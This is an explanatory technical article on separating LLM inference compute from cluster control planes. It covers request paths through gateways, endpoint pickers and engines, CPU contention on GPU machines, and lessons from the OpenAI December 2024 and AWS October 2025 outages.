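# Inference isolation: separating model compute from the control plane

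## The two planes and how a model answers a request

Inference isolation is the practice of keeping the machines and software that run a large language model separate from the systems that manage them. Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. It happens on accelerators, which are processors (usually GPUs) with their own fast memory. The control plane consists of the systems that decide which model goes on which machine, start more copies when demand rises and roll out new settings. The data plane is everything a request must pass through to get its answer, including the accelerators. Isolation is meant to stop an overload, a fault or a break-in on one plane from spreading to the other.

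No agreed standard defines "inference isolation", and vendors divide their systems into different planes. KServe's *Data Plane*, from an open-source project for serving models, describes a data plane and a control plane. NVIDIA's *Overall Architecture* describes three planes in its Dynamo serving system, one for requests, one for control, and one for storage and events. NVIDIA's *Architecture* splits the same system's communications into discovery, requests and events. A vendor's claim to offer inference isolation therefore means little until the vendor lists which components sit on each side of the boundary and which failures it should stop.

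### From routers to cloud services

The terms "data plane" and "control plane" come from networking. A router moves packets according to a table of rules, and something has to write that table. *Software-Defined Networking (SDN)*, a terminology guide by Haleplidis, Pentikousis and colleagues (2015), defines the forwarding plane, or data plane, as the part that handles packets on instructions from the control plane. The control plane decides how packets should travel and sends those decisions to the devices. Engineers were discussing this split before 1998, in telephone signaling among other fields. The guide also defines a separate "management plane" for monitoring and configuring devices, but Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and most people who run model services count configuration as control-plane work.

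According to AWS's *Control planes and data planes*, a control plane provides the administrative interfaces for creating, reading, updating, deleting and listing resources, while a data plane provides the service's primary function. For example, EC2 is the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. According to the Amazon Builders' Library's *Static stability using Availability Zones*, its control plane launches a server by finding a physical machine with room, allocating a network interface, preparing a storage volume, generating credentials, installing firewall rules, recording the results in several data stores and sending the new configuration out to the network. Once the server is running, the data plane routes its packets and reads and writes its disk.

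The steps in that list are most of the reason AWS expects control planes to fail more often, since more steps mean more dependencies that can break. AWS deliberately keeps its data planes simpler, so it calls failures there "statistically less likely". The Amazon Builders' Library gives two more reasons for separating the planes, neither of which depends on failure rates. Data planes often handle orders of magnitude more traffic, so the two planes need to scale differently. Most customers also care more about keeping their existing servers running than about launching new ones. AWS uses the term "static stability" for a data plane's ability to keep running in its last known state when the control plane fails.

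AWS bases these claims on engineering experience and gives no failure counts. Its argument from simplicity also applies less well to language models than to routers. A router does a small, uniform job, while the data plane of a model service contains schedulers, caches and large data transfers between accelerators, so it is not obvious that the control plane is more fragile. The arguments from traffic volume and from what customers care about apply to language models much better.

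### One request, step by step

A customer's program sends a prompt over the internet to a gateway. The gateway, or a service behind it, authenticates the customer, typically by checking a secret key, so the company knows whom to bill and whose limits apply. In KServe's design for language models, the gateway also tracks usage and enforces rate limits.

Next, the system must choose a server. The *Introduction* to Kubernetes' Gateway API Inference Extension describes one way to do this. (Kubernetes is a widely used system for managing clusters of machines.) The gateway selects a pool of model servers, then passes the request's details to an endpoint picker. The endpoint picker chooses a server based on measurements from the servers, such as their current load, and the gateway forwards the request to it.

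In Dynamo, a frontend validates the request and converts its text into tokens, the word fragments that a model processes and generates. A router then picks a worker based on its load and how much of the prompt's computation it already has in memory from earlier requests.

The request has now reached an inference engine, the program that holds the model on accelerators and generates output. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced vLLM, a common inference engine. vLLM's *Architecture Overview* describes several cooperating processes. An "API server" process receives requests, converts text to tokens if nothing upstream has done so, and sends results back. It is unrelated to the Kubernetes API server, which belongs to the control plane. An engine core process runs the scheduler and manages accelerator memory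 in a continuous loop. Each GPU has its own worker process that runs the model. A request waits in a queue until the scheduler finds room for it.

The model then reads the prompt in a phase called prefill. Because all the prompt's tokens are available from the start, the accelerator can process them in parallel, and at the end of prefill the model produces the first token of its answer. It generates the rest in a phase called decode, one token at a time, because each new token depends on all the tokens before it. As tokens appear, the engine converts them back into text and streams it to the customer. Decode stops when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit, or when the customer cancels.

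Some operators run the two phases on different accelerators. In NVIDIA's version, a prefill worker reads the prompt, the router sends the request to a decode worker, and the intermediate results move directly from one GPU's memory to the other's. *Mind the Delay* (2026) explains that this keeps the two phases from interfering with each other, but the transfer adds overhead.

Operators measure two delays. *LLM-Emu* (2026) defines time to first token (TTFT) as the delay from receiving a request to generating the first token, and time per output token (TPOT) as the average time for each token after that. Prefill mostly determines TTFT, according to *Prefill-Decode Aggregation or Disaggregation* (2025), but TTFT also includes any time the request spends in a queue. TPOT reflects decode. A service can start a reply quickly and then generate the rest slowly, or the reverse.

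### Why neighbors on an accelerator slow each other down

To generate a token, the model needs intermediate results, called keys and values, for every earlier token in the prompt and the answer. The engine keeps these in a KV cache in accelerator memory so that it doesn't have to recompute them at each step. The cache grows with every token, and the engine ordinarily releases a request's share only when the request completes.

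An inference engine cannot know in advance how long an answer will be, so it must allocate memory without knowing how much each request will need. *A Survey of LLM Inference Systems* (2025) counts this among the field's main challenges. Older engines reserved enough memory for the longest answer each request might produce, and much of it went unused. vLLM, introduced by Kwon and colleagues, instead allocates memory in small fixed-size blocks as the answer grows, much as an operating system does for programs.

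Engines also process many requests together in a batch, because each decode step reads the entire model from memory, and doing that for one customer's next token would waste most of the accelerator's capacity. *GAUSS* (2026) describes how early systems waited for every request in a fixed batch to finish, which left the slots of shorter requests idle until the longest one was done. A system called Orca introduced continuous batching, which admits new requests and releases finished ones after every generation step.

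However, every request in the batch has to wait for the same step to end. In tests on an NVIDIA H800 GPU, *Asymptotic Optimality of $c\mu$-Rule for LLM Inference Scheduling under Memory Constraint* (2026) found that a step's duration rises roughly linearly with the number of prompt tokens in it and with the amount of KV cache data the accelerator has to move. One customer's long prompt therefore delays the other customers' answers. *Mind the Delay* notes that if the engine processes a long prompt all at once, the answers already in progress stop until that processing is done.

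Engines reduce this by cutting long prompts into pieces, a technique called chunked prefill. vLLM's *Optimization and Tuning* says that each step takes all the pending decode work first, then fills the rest of a token budget with pieces of prompts. The operator sets the budget. A larger budget shortens TTFT, and a smaller one speeds up answers already under way, so the setting only shifts delay from some customers to others.

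Sometimes the running requests outgrow the memory, and the engine removes one from the accelerator to free space for the rest. This is called preemption. By default, vLLM discards the removed request's KV cache and recomputes it when space returns. An engine can instead copy the cache elsewhere first and reload it later. *Tiered KV Cache Offloading in vLLM* (Ozeri, Harnik and colleagues, 2026) describes keeping evicted data in the host machine's memory, in storage or on other machines. Reloading saves computation, but the preempted customer still waits. *Queuing for Inference* (2026) adds that memory pressure can reduce the rate at which the whole system serves requests, so a service may lose capacity when it is busy.

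### How the engine got onto the machine

Before any of these steps can happen, the control plane has to put the engine on its machine. Many services use Kubernetes as their control plane. A Kubernetes cluster consists of worker machines, called nodes, and the control plane that manages them. Programs run on the nodes in containers, which package a program with what it needs to run, and Kubernetes groups containers into pods.

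Suppose an operator has five copies of an engine and wants a sixth. Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture* names the components that handle the request. It goes first to the Kubernetes API server, the control plane's entry point, which records the new number in a database, usually etcd. A controller, a program that continually compares the recorded target with what exists, finds one pod too few and creates a record for it. The scheduler assigns the new pod to a node with suitable resources. An agent on that node, the kubelet, starts the containers and checks that they stay healthy. Finally, another controller adds the pod to the list of addresses behind the service's name. Automatic scaling works in much the same way, except that a program requests the extra copy. In Dynamo this program is the Planner, which calculates the number of workers from live measurements.

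The list of addresses matters because pods come and go, and the programs in a cluster have to find each other, which is called service discovery. They usually do this by name. Each cluster normally runs its own DNS server, which translates a service's name into an address, and Kubernetes automatically points every container to that server. Dynamo on Kubernetes instead has workers register as Kubernetes objects, and its routers watch those objects for changes.

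Either way, a request can complete without touching the API server and still depend on an address that came from the control plane. When a request to a worker fails, NVIDIA's Dynamo avoids that worker for five seconds by default, which gives discovery time to update.

The control plane's programs often run on dedicated nodes in larger production clusters. In small clusters they may share nodes with ordinary workloads, which for a model service would mean sharing with an engine.

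### Four sources of trouble

Of the people who can cause trouble, an operator who makes a mistake has the most power. The control plane sends out a wrong setting or a faulty new version with full authority, and every component carries out the instruction correctly. For EC2, AWS updates different Availability Zones (groups of facilities that share no power supply with other zones) on different days, so that a bad release affects only one zone.

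Ordinary overload happens when requests arrive faster than the accelerators can process them, even without a mistake or an attacker. *Flow-Controlled Scheduling for LLM Inference with Provable Stability Guarantees* (2026) derives a condition that any stable system must satisfy. Once demand violates it, delays keep growing under every scheduling policy, so the operator has to add capacity or reject requests. NVIDIA lists request rejection among Dynamo's protections for this reason.

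A hostile paying customer has a valid key and passes authentication. The customer can fill the KV cache by sending long prompts and asking for long answers, which breaks no rule and may be hard to tell from honest heavy use. Most services have many tenants, the customers or teams that share the same machinery, so this harms the other tenants. The hostile tenant can also time the replies to its own requests to learn something about them. This is a side channel, a way to learn secrets from timing, contention or traffic instead of from the output.

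The intruder has gone further and runs their own code on one machine, perhaps through a flaw in the engine. Rate limits no longer matter much. The risk now depends on the credentials stored on that machine, the data in its memory, and its network path to the Kubernetes API server.

Any of the four can exhaust a resource, and the shortage affects both planes when they share that resource. For example, an engine and a control-plane program on the same node compete for processor time, and either can starve the other. vLLM needs at least two CPU cores plus one for each GPU, and it slows badly with fewer. Similarly, if hundreds of engines restart at once and flood the API server, the operator's command to stop them waits behind their requests. Running the engine and the control-plane program on separate machines removes the competition for processor time, and reserving separate API server capacity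 for operators' commands addresses the flood.

Separating the planes does not stop tenants from competing for resources inside the data plane. One tenant's long prompt can still delay another's answer, and a full KV cache can still force preemption, because both tenants share that plane. The remedies are limits on each tenant, different scheduling, or separate engines. Separation helps only indirectly, because an operator whose control plane still responds can add machines or cut off the tenant responsible.

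## Deciding which plane each component belongs to

It is better to sort components by what would happen if they stopped than by their names, because vendors use the same words for different things. The test is whether requests that the service already accepts would start to fail if the component stopped now, and how soon. These requests are the ordinary traffic from existing customers to models that are already running, including requests that arrive a minute from now. Launching a new model or issuing a key to a new customer doesn't count.

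If requests fail as soon as a component stops, it belongs to the data plane. If they fail only after something else changes, such as a machine dying or demand outgrowing the running engines, it belongs to the control plane. Some components fall in between because other components cache their answers. If the gateway caches each valid key for ten minutes and the key database stops, a customer who called recently can continue for up to ten minutes, but requests from one who last called yesterday fail immediately. An operator who needs an hour to restore that database should treat it as part of the data plane.

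The test only covers what happens when a component stops. A deployment system belongs in the control plane because it can be down for a day without disrupting any requests, but it can still do harm by sending a faulty setting to every engine in a minute.

### The easier components

The gateway and the inference engine clearly belong to the data plane. If the gateway stops, no request can enter, and the answers streaming through it break off. If an engine stops, its running requests fail unless another engine can take them over. NVIDIA lists this kind of request migration among Dynamo's protections.

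Authentication belongs to both planes. The control plane creates and revokes keys, and the data plane checks a key on each request. Rate limiting is divided the same way. An operator sets the limits through the control plane, but the counters that enforce them are on the request path. If the counters stop, the gateway must either reject everyone or admit everyone, and admitting everyone removes the protection against a hostile customer. Some operators buy authentication and rate limiting in a single "API management" product, which sounds like control-plane software but is on the path of every request.

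If the autoscaler stops, the running copies of a model continue, and customers notice nothing until demand exceeds what those copies can handle. The exception is a service that saves accelerators by removing every copy of an idle model. Red Hat describes how KServe starts a new copy when the next request for such a model arrives. That request has to wait for the autoscaler, the Kubernetes API server, the Kubernetes scheduler and the model store, so the whole control plane is on the request path for that model. An operator who wants separation has to keep at least one copy running, and preferably enough to survive the loss of a machine.

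The model store holds the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. A running engine has already loaded them into accelerator memory, so it needs the store again only when it restarts. The store belongs with the control plane because only launches depend on it, even though it doesn't decide anything. llm-d, an open-source project that distributes requests among engines on Kubernetes, can reduce reliance on the store by having one pod download the weights and the others copy them directly from that pod's GPU memory. New engines then depend on a running engine instead of the store.

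Which plane telemetry belongs to depends on how it is used. If the system behind the dashboards stops, operators can't monitor the service, but requests continue. Routers use live measurements from the engines to choose where to send each request, and without fresh measurements their choices get worse within seconds. Those measurements belong to the data plane, even if the same software collects the dashboard data too.

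### A router that people call a scheduler

The endpoint picker is the hardest component to place. As llm-d's *InferencePool* explains, the proxy (the program that forwards requests) "parks" each request until the picker returns the address of a specific pod. If the picker stops, the proxy has no address to send the parked requests to.

Components called "scheduler" can belong to different planes. When Red Hat (2026) traced a request through llm-d, the pod running the picker had "scheduler" in its name. Kubernetes has its own scheduler, which assigns new pods to machines, and an inference engine has one that selects requests for each step. The Kubernetes scheduler can be down for days without affecting a running engine, but even a second's outage in the picker or the engine's scheduler affects requests.

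By the test, the picker belongs to the data plane. A network's control plane writes its table before packets arrive, and a router can keep using that table if the control plane fails. The picker leaves no such table. It makes a new decision after each request arrives, based on queues and caches that change constantly. There is still a reasonable argument for calling it a control component. In networking, deciding where packets go is control-plane work and moving them is data-plane work, and here the picker decides while the proxy moves the data. llm-d uses the words this way. Its documentation says that the proxy "handles the data plane", and its *Router Operations Guide* refers to the picker as "control plane intelligence".

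A fallback can reduce the effect of a picker failure. Gateway API Inference Extension's *API Reference* defines two settings for this case. With FailOpen, the gateway chooses a model server itself, and with FailClose, it drops the request. Operators should check which one they have, because the defaults differ. llm-d's description of the underlying Kubernetes resource gives FailClose as the default, but its installation package for a standalone router enables fail-open behavior, and an example configuration from the Gateway API Inference Extension sets FailOpen. Someone who writes the resource by hand and omits the setting could therefore end up with a service that rejects all its traffic whenever the picker stops.

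llm-d tested failing open by killing the active picker while sending about 600 requests to two simulated model servers. It repeated this in eight configurations, with and without a standby picker, and between 98.1% and 100% of requests succeeded. The errors occurred as connections closed at the moment the pod died. These were small tests, and the published counts for two of the eight runs don't add up, but they support the basic claim that a proxy can continue without its picker.

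They don't show that it can continue at full load. In llm-d benchmarks that Red Hat reports, a test cluster produced about 8,730 tokens per second with cache-aware routing, which favors engines that already hold part of a prompt's results, and about 4,400 with routing that ignored the caches. Suppose that cluster is running at 70% of its cache-aware capacity when the picker fails. The proxy then chooses engines without regard to their caches, and demand is almost 40% above what the cluster can handle. The project's own benchmark may favor its router, and a service whose customers' prompts have little in common would lose less. Failing open is safe only if the service has enough spare capacity to run without the picker.

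The same reasoning applies to the cache index, the record of which engine holds which prompts' results. Requests can succeed without the index, but engines repeat work they could have skipped, first tokens take longer, and a busy service may become overloaded. The index belongs to the data plane for any operator who counts on avoiding that repeated work when buying accelerators.

Where llm-d's picker runs and what it depends on matter as much as which plane it is assigned to. In standalone mode, the proxy runs in the same pod as the picker by default, so if the whole pod fails, no proxy is left to fail open. The guide describes a setting that runs the proxy separately. The picker also depends on the control plane, because it watches Kubernetes for changes to the list of engines and, by default, several pickers elect one leader. If the API server stops, the list grows stale, but the old addresses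 keep working. The election may be a bigger problem, since Kubernetes programs usually record their leader through the API server. An operator should test what the leader does when it can't renew its claim. Version 0.9 of llm-d reduces the risk by letting standby pickers route requests too, where they previously returned errors.

The same release makes the picker a source of autoscaling signals, such as queue length. If the picker fails, the autoscaler can lose its data on demand just as the service loses capacity.

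### How three vendors draw the line

In Red Hat's *Separation of control plane and data plane*, KServe manages the life cycle of models, scales them and exposes their interfaces, while llm-d distributes requests among engines. This division agrees with the test, but the terminology is inconsistent. Red Hat calls llm-d a "data-plane orchestration layer", while the llm-d project calls it "an inference control plane" in its release notes for version 0.8.

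Red Hat's main reason for the split is that teams can replace an engine or a scheduler without redesigning everything else. That is a good reason, but it concerns software maintenance and doesn't show that inference survives a KServe outage. Red Hat also says KServe routes each request to the right version of a model and keeps the connection open while tokens stream back. Gateways and other programs that KServe configures probably do much of this. A builder needs to find out which programs do what, because stopping KServe's controllers and stopping its gateway have very different effects.

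NVIDIA's division of Dynamo's components fits the test. The router is in the request plane, along with the frontend and the prefill and decode workers. The control plane contains the Planner, the Kubernetes operator that applies changes, the discovery system and the software that places groups of workers on machines.

Dynamo's storage and events plane is harder to classify. Its NIXL component usually carries the prompt's results from prefill workers to decode workers when the two phases run on different accelerators, so requests fail almost immediately if it stops. Another part publishes events that tell routers what each worker has cached. Losing those events makes routing less efficient but doesn't directly cause requests to fail. A third part moves cached data between GPU memory and slower storage. An operator who gave the whole plane the same level of protection would either underprotect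 the transfers or overprotect the events.

In Dynamo's integrated mode, the Dynamo worker and the inference engine run in a single process, so a crash in either takes down both. An experimental alternative runs an unmodified engine server beside a separate, CPU-only Dynamo program called a sidecar. Requests go directly to the engine, while discovery and events pass through the sidecar. If the sidecar crashes, a running request could in principle finish, but routers would probably stop finding that engine for new ones. This is a cleaner separation, but NVIDIA says the sidecar mode doesn't yet have all the features of the integrated one.

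Baseten, a company that hosts models for customers, runs its control plane and its models in separate clusters. *Control plane vs workload plane in model serving infrastructure* describes one central Kubernetes cluster that builds software images, deploys them, collects metrics and serves the customer-facing management tools. Many GPU clusters, which Baseten calls workload planes, run the models in different regions and clouds. The central cluster handles no prompts or answers, which Baseten says reduces the attack surface.

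Each GPU cluster scales its own models within limits that the central cluster sets, and it keeps a local cache of software images. If the central cluster stopped, running models should therefore continue and scale, but new releases would stop. A GPU cluster might also be unable to start an image missing from its cache. Each GPU cluster is a complete Kubernetes cluster with its own API server, so by the definitions used here it contains both a control plane and a data plane. Baseten has separated its company-wide management from inference, but it still has to separate the two planes within each GPU cluster.

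The central cluster balances load across the GPU clusters even though no requests pass through it. Presumably it sends routing instructions to another component that forwards the requests. A customer should ask how long those instructions stay usable without updates, and where Baseten checks keys.

### Inside one machine

A boundary between clusters doesn't stop programs on the same machine from interfering with each other. To serve a model, a GPU needs the machine's CPU to convert text into tokens, choose requests for each step and start the GPU's work, so delays on the CPU leave the GPU idle.

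With one model spread across four GPUs, vLLM divides this work among six processes: a web server, an engine core and four GPU workers. An eight-GPU machine that runs four copies of a model, each on two GPUs, has 17 processes, because each copy has its own web server and engine core and one more process coordinates the copies. These separate processes all compete for the same CPU cores unless the operator arranges otherwise.

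Chung, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference*, measured how much this competition slows inference. They ran vLLM on four and eight GPUs under a steady load of requests, many with long prompts, and timed separate test requests while varying the number of CPU cores. Going from one core more than the number of GPUs to an ample number of cores cut TTFT by a factor of 1.47 to 7.11. In some configurations with too few cores, the test requests timed out at 200 seconds. Tokenization had saturated the CPU and delayed the GPU work, so requests stayed in the system longer while more arrived.

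Chung and colleagues also tested the minimum in vLLM's guidance, two more cores than GPUs, which gives each engine process a core. TTFT was still 2.63 times as long on average as with plenty of cores, because the tokenizer alone started more threads than the remaining cores could run. They conclude that fewer than four to eight cores per GPU risks a measurable slowdown. According to a copy of vLLM's guide hosted by Mintlify, one virtual CPU is only half a physical core with hyperthreading. Buyers of cloud machines therefore need twice as many virtual CPUs as the minimum number of cores when hyperthreading is on.

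The delay came from GPUs waiting for each other. When several GPUs share a model, they have to exchange results during each step, and if the CPU starts the exchange late on one GPU, all the others wait. These exchanges took 3.47 times as long with 6 CPU cores as with 32, while the time for each computing operation differed by less than 1%. NVIDIA's standard monitoring tool counts a waiting GPU as busy, so a dashboard can show high GPU use while little useful work is happening.

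Inference requests caused all of this contention, so moving control-plane programs off the machine would not have fixed it, but adding CPU cores would have. Cores are cheap compared with GPUs. Chung and colleagues estimate that adding 16 virtual CPUs to a cloud machine with eight H100 GPUs would raise its hourly price by about 1.5%.

Other programs on the same machine can do similar damage. In *Measurement-Driven Diagnosis and Mitigation of Host-CPU Co-location Interference*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran vLLM on one GPU beside eight different CPU workloads. The worst was nginx, a common web server and proxy, which cut the engine's throughput by 78.8% and raised TPOT by 362%. The file compressor 7zip cut throughput by only 5.4%. A gateway does much the same kind of work as nginx, so it shouldn't share CPU cores with the engine, even though both belong to the data plane.

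*Blink* (Siavashi, Scazzariello and colleagues, 2026) found a similar sensitivity on more powerful hardware. Three widely used engines kept only 28% to 54% of their normal throughput when they ran alongside CPU-heavy jobs. In a separate test with vLLM on an H100, a heavy compression job raised 99th-percentile TTFT from 150 milliseconds to about 21 seconds, while average TPOT rose only from 13.0 to 14.8 milliseconds. Cheng and colleagues saw a large increase in TPOT, so operators need to monitor both measures to detect this problem.

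Some operating-system settings help much more than others. Cheng and colleagues found that lowering the other job's priority or its share of processor time did almost nothing in most cases. Giving the engine core real-time priority, which lets it run ahead of ordinary programs, kept throughput losses below 7% for six of the eight workloads, compared with running alone at the same priority. Keeping the other job on a different processor chip worked better for jobs that use memory and caches heavily. For a video-encoding job, it limited the increase in TTFT to 9.4%, compared with 58.4% under real-time priority.

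Reserving cores for the engine also helps, but only partly. Siavashi and colleagues reserved six cores for vLLM and confined the compression job to the rest, but the engine still completed about 17% fewer requests than when it ran alone. Programs on separate cores can still compete for a processor's shared cache and its access to memory, which may explain why Cheng and colleagues got good results from using separate chips.

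Real-time priority can slow the control plane. When Cheng and colleagues applied it in every case, the other jobs lost about 57% of their performance on average. Slowing the kubelet, which reports the machine's health to Kubernetes, could delay its reports and make a healthy machine look dead. None of these studies tested the kubelet or ordinary monitoring agents. These programs are light and may cause as little trouble as 7zip did, but an operator who gives the engine real-time priority should check that they still get enough processor time.

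Siavashi and colleagues propose a more radical solution called Blink, which moves scheduling onto the GPU and request handling onto a programmable network card, so the CPU takes no part in generating tokens. Blink's performance stayed stable when the CPU-heavy jobs ran alongside it. The researchers describe engine scheduling as a "control path" and argue that language models undermine the traditional separation of control from data. Their measurements show that scheduling decisions have to be made next to the GPU for each token. By the test, however, these decisions were always data-plane work, and moving them onto the GPU does not change the boundary with cluster management. Blink is a research system, and most operators will have to work with engines that need the CPU.

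The practical step is to keep CPU-heavy programs off GPU machines, and the endpoint picker can be CPU-heavy. In llm-d's benchmarks with 100,000-token prompts, it used up to 46.5 cores at about 99 requests per second. With 100 engine pods and no traffic, it used about 7.5 cores just reading the pods' metrics.

### A small deployment, sorted

The table describes a company that serves one model from two machines with four GPUs each and one engine per machine. A cloud provider runs the Kubernetes control plane, and three ordinary machines run everything else that the company manages. The gateway caches valid keys for ten minutes and admits requests if the rate-limit counters are unavailable. The picker runs in its own pod and is set to FailOpen, and the autoscaler never scales below two engines. The table depends on these settings. If the autoscaler could remove both engines, for example, three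 of the control-plane rows would move to the data plane whenever the model was idle.

| Component | What happens to accepted requests if it stops | Plane | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | All fail at once | Data | Ordinary machines, two copies |
| Key checking | Fail at once for customers with no remembered key, within ten minutes for the rest | Data | Ordinary machines |
| Key creation and revocation | Continue | Control | Ordinary machines |
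| Rate-limit counters | Continue without limits | Data | Ordinary machines |
| Endpoint picker | A few may fail, then the gateway chooses engines blindly | Data | Ordinary machines, two copies |
| Cache index | Continue with slower first tokens, and may overload the engines at busy times | Data | Inside the picker |
| Inference engine | Those on the failed engine fail at once, and the other engine takes new ones at half the capacity | Data | GPU machines, with at least 16 to 32 physical cores each |
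| Live engine measurements | Continue, but the picker chooses worse within seconds | Data | GPU machines |
| Kubernetes API server and scheduler | Continue until an engine or machine needs replacing | Control | Cloud provider |
| Autoscaler | Continue until demand outgrows the running engines | Control | Ordinary machines |
| Model store | Continue until an engine restarts | Control | Remote storage |
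| Deployment system | Continue | Control | Ordinary machines |
| Dashboards and stored logs | Continue, but operators can't see problems | Control | Ordinary machines |

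## Keeping inference running when the control plane fails

Customer requests don't pass through the Kubernetes API server, so a running engine should keep serving them when that server fails. But on December 11, 2024, an overloaded control plane took down ChatGPT, OpenAI's API and its video generator Sora, and the last models took four hours and 22 minutes to recover. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) explains the failure in unusual detail.

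### The outage of December 11, 2024

OpenAI runs hundreds of Kubernetes clusters. Its engineers wanted better measurements of the clusters' control planes, so they built a telemetry service that ran on every node. They merged the change at 2:23 p.m. Pacific time, and the deployment system applied it to all clusters between 2:51 and 3:20. The service's configuration made each node send resource-intensive calls to the Kubernetes API server, and those calls used more resources in larger clusters. Thousands of nodes sent them at once, which overwhelmed the API servers and brought down the control plane in most of the large clusters.

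Customers noticed nothing at first, because each of OpenAI's nodes kept a cache of recent DNS answers that let programs find each other. These answers were old but still correct. As they expired over about 20 minutes, services lost the addresses of other services they needed and began to fail. With the caches empty, programs also sent many more lookups to the DNS servers, which put further load on the control plane.

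The caches delayed the outage, but they also hid the damage while the rollout continued. Alerts fired at 3:13 and customers felt the first effects at 3:16, when the change had already reached most of the clusters it would reach. The outage was worst at 3:40, 20 minutes after the rollout finished, which fits the time the cached records took to expire.

Engineers identified the cause at 3:16. They needed to remove the telemetry service, but that required the API server, which was too overloaded to respond. In parallel, they shrank the clusters so that fewer nodes were making calls, blocked network access to the administrative interfaces to prevent new resource-intensive calls, and gave the API servers more resources. They also moved traffic to healthier clusters. The first cluster recovered at 4:36, 80 minutes after the diagnosis.

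After engineers regained control, many services in some clusters tried to download what they needed at the same time, hit resource limits and needed manual help. ChatGPT recovered fully at 7:01 p.m., and the last API models recovered at 7:38 p.m.

### Why the staging cluster showed nothing

The day before, OpenAI had tried the telemetry service in a staging cluster, which is used for testing changes, and found no problems. Before the rollout, it also checked processor and memory use in all its clusters because it worried the new service would take resources from running programs. Neither check measured the load on the API servers.

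A small cluster would have shown very little of that load anyway. If each of a cluster's N nodes makes one call, and the load from each call is proportional to N, the total load is proportional to N². A cluster with 100 times as many nodes therefore has 10,000 times the load.

Mauskop (2024), in *Breaking down OpenAI's outage*, explains how a harmless-looking call can put a heavy load on the Kubernetes control plane. Mauskop works at Render, a company that hosts software on Kubernetes. A telemetry program often starts by requesting a list of the pods on its own node. But etcd indexes pods by namespace (a grouping of objects within a cluster), not by node. Unless the request allows an answer from the API server's cache, the server reads every pod in the cluster from etcd and discards nearly all of them. OpenAI doesn't say which calls its service made, so this is only a likely example.

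With 20 pods per node, a 50-node staging cluster has 1,000 pods and a 5,000-node cluster has 100,000. If every node lists all the pods once, the API server reads 50,000 pod records in the staging cluster and 500 million in the large one. If the staging API server handled its 50,000 records in a tenth of a second, the large cluster would need almost 17 minutes at the same speed. Large clusters have more powerful API servers, but not the 10,000 times more powerful they would need to be to finish as quickly.

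Measuring API server load at two cluster sizes is an easy precaution. If doubling the nodes quadruples the load, the change isn't safe for a large cluster, even if the load in staging is small. Limiting each program's use of the API server would also have contained the damage.

### DNS servers that couldn't restart

OpenAI wrote that its services depended on the control plane because the API server "is required for DNS resolution". Mauskop thinks this is slightly wrong in a way that matters. CoreDNS, the DNS server that most Kubernetes clusters run, keeps its records in memory and can answer from them while the API server is down. It needs the API server only when it starts.

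In January 2022, a jump in etcd's memory use overloaded the control plane of a Render cluster in Frankfurt. At first only new deployments and scheduled jobs failed. Then Render's engineers rebooted the control-plane nodes. The DNS servers ran on the same nodes and couldn't start again without the API server, so requests to services that had been running normally began to fail.

The setup tool kubeadm puts CoreDNS on the control-plane nodes by default because no other nodes have joined the cluster yet, and Mauskop suspects that many operators leave it there. Render changed a few lines of configuration to run CoreDNS only on worker nodes, and it moved etcd to dedicated nodes. In May 2024 a telemetry service overwhelmed several of Render's control planes at once, and this time the company contained the impact.

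Mauskop suggests that OpenAI also ran its DNS servers on control-plane nodes, and that either the overload or the attempt to scale up the API servers restarted them. OpenAI's write-up doesn't say where its DNS servers ran. Render's two incidents make the mechanism credible, and moving DNS servers off control-plane nodes takes so little effort that an operator should do it regardless. But it would only have made OpenAI's outage less severe, because the telemetry service would still have overloaded the API servers and locked the engineers out. The DNS servers would also still have needed enough capacity for the surge of lookups when the nodes' caches expired.

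### Working from the last known state

The general remedy is static stability. According to AWS's *Static stability*, a launched EC2 server needs nothing from the control plane to keep running or to start again after a reboot. A DNS fault in AWS's Northern Virginia region tested this in October 2025 by disabling DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) reports that customers had trouble launching new EC2 servers for about 14 hours, but servers already running stayed healthy throughout.

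An engine in an ordinary Kubernetes pod has only part of this protection. It keeps running without the API server, but if its machine reboots, the kubelet normally has to fetch its list of pods from the API server before starting them.

A model service's most important state is its list of engine addresses. The gateway and the endpoint picker should each save the last good list to disk and read it when they start. If they hold it only in memory, they can work until someone restarts them and then fail, as Render's DNS servers did.

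The Amazon Builders' Library's *Avoiding overload in distributed systems by putting the smaller service in control* describes a version of this for large fleets. The control plane periodically writes its configuration to files in S3, Amazon's storage service, and the data-plane servers download and cache them. The files remain available when the control plane fails, so even a new server can join during an outage. The approach doesn't suit configuration that is both large and constantly changing, or changes that must arrive within a few seconds. It suits a list of several hundred engines, which is small and changes slowly. Queue lengths and cache contents change much faster, but the picker can get those directly from the engines.

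DNS caches need a similar change. They should refresh records often and keep the old answer when a refresh fails. This is better than making the records last longer, say 12 hours instead of 20 minutes, which would leave programs using old addresses for up to 12 hours even on an ordinary day. If OpenAI's nodes had kept old answers this way, most of its services could probably have kept finding each other during the outage, because pods rarely move when the control plane can't move them. The cache also has to raise an alert when its refreshes fail. Otherwise it hides the fault for hours, rather than for minutes as OpenAI's caches did.

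Old addresses become more dangerous when the control plane only partly fails. If Kubernetes can still replace pods but can't publish their new addresses, the address list becomes more outdated with every replacement. Another program might receive an old engine's address, and the gateway would then send it a customer's prompt. The gateway should verify the engine's identity, for example by checking its certificate, before sending anything.

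The gateway also has to drop dead engines by itself when the control plane isn't updating its list, and it can drop too many. During the October 2025 outage, AWS's load balancers began using new servers before their network configuration had arrived. Health checks on healthy equipment alternately failed and passed, and the automation took working capacity out of service. Engineers eventually restored that capacity by turning off automatic failover. AWS is now adding a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. A gateway needs a similar limit, so that if most of its engines seem to fail at once, it keeps sending requests to some of them in case the checks are wrong.

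### Updates that a server should refuse

Keeping the last known state helps when updates stop arriving. It doesn't help when a wrong update arrives and the data plane accepts it.

The October 2025 outage began with an incorrect update to DynamoDB's DNS records. One AWS program regularly produced plans for these records, and three copies of another program applied them. Each copy checked once, before starting, that its plan was newer than the previous one. After this check, one copy was unusually delayed, and in the meantime another copy applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow copy then overwrote the new plan with its old one. The cleanup deleted that old plan, which removed every address for DynamoDB in the region, and the automation couldn't repair the empty record. The slow copy's check was out of date by the time it wrote its changes. Checking the version again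 as part of each write would have prevented the overwrite.

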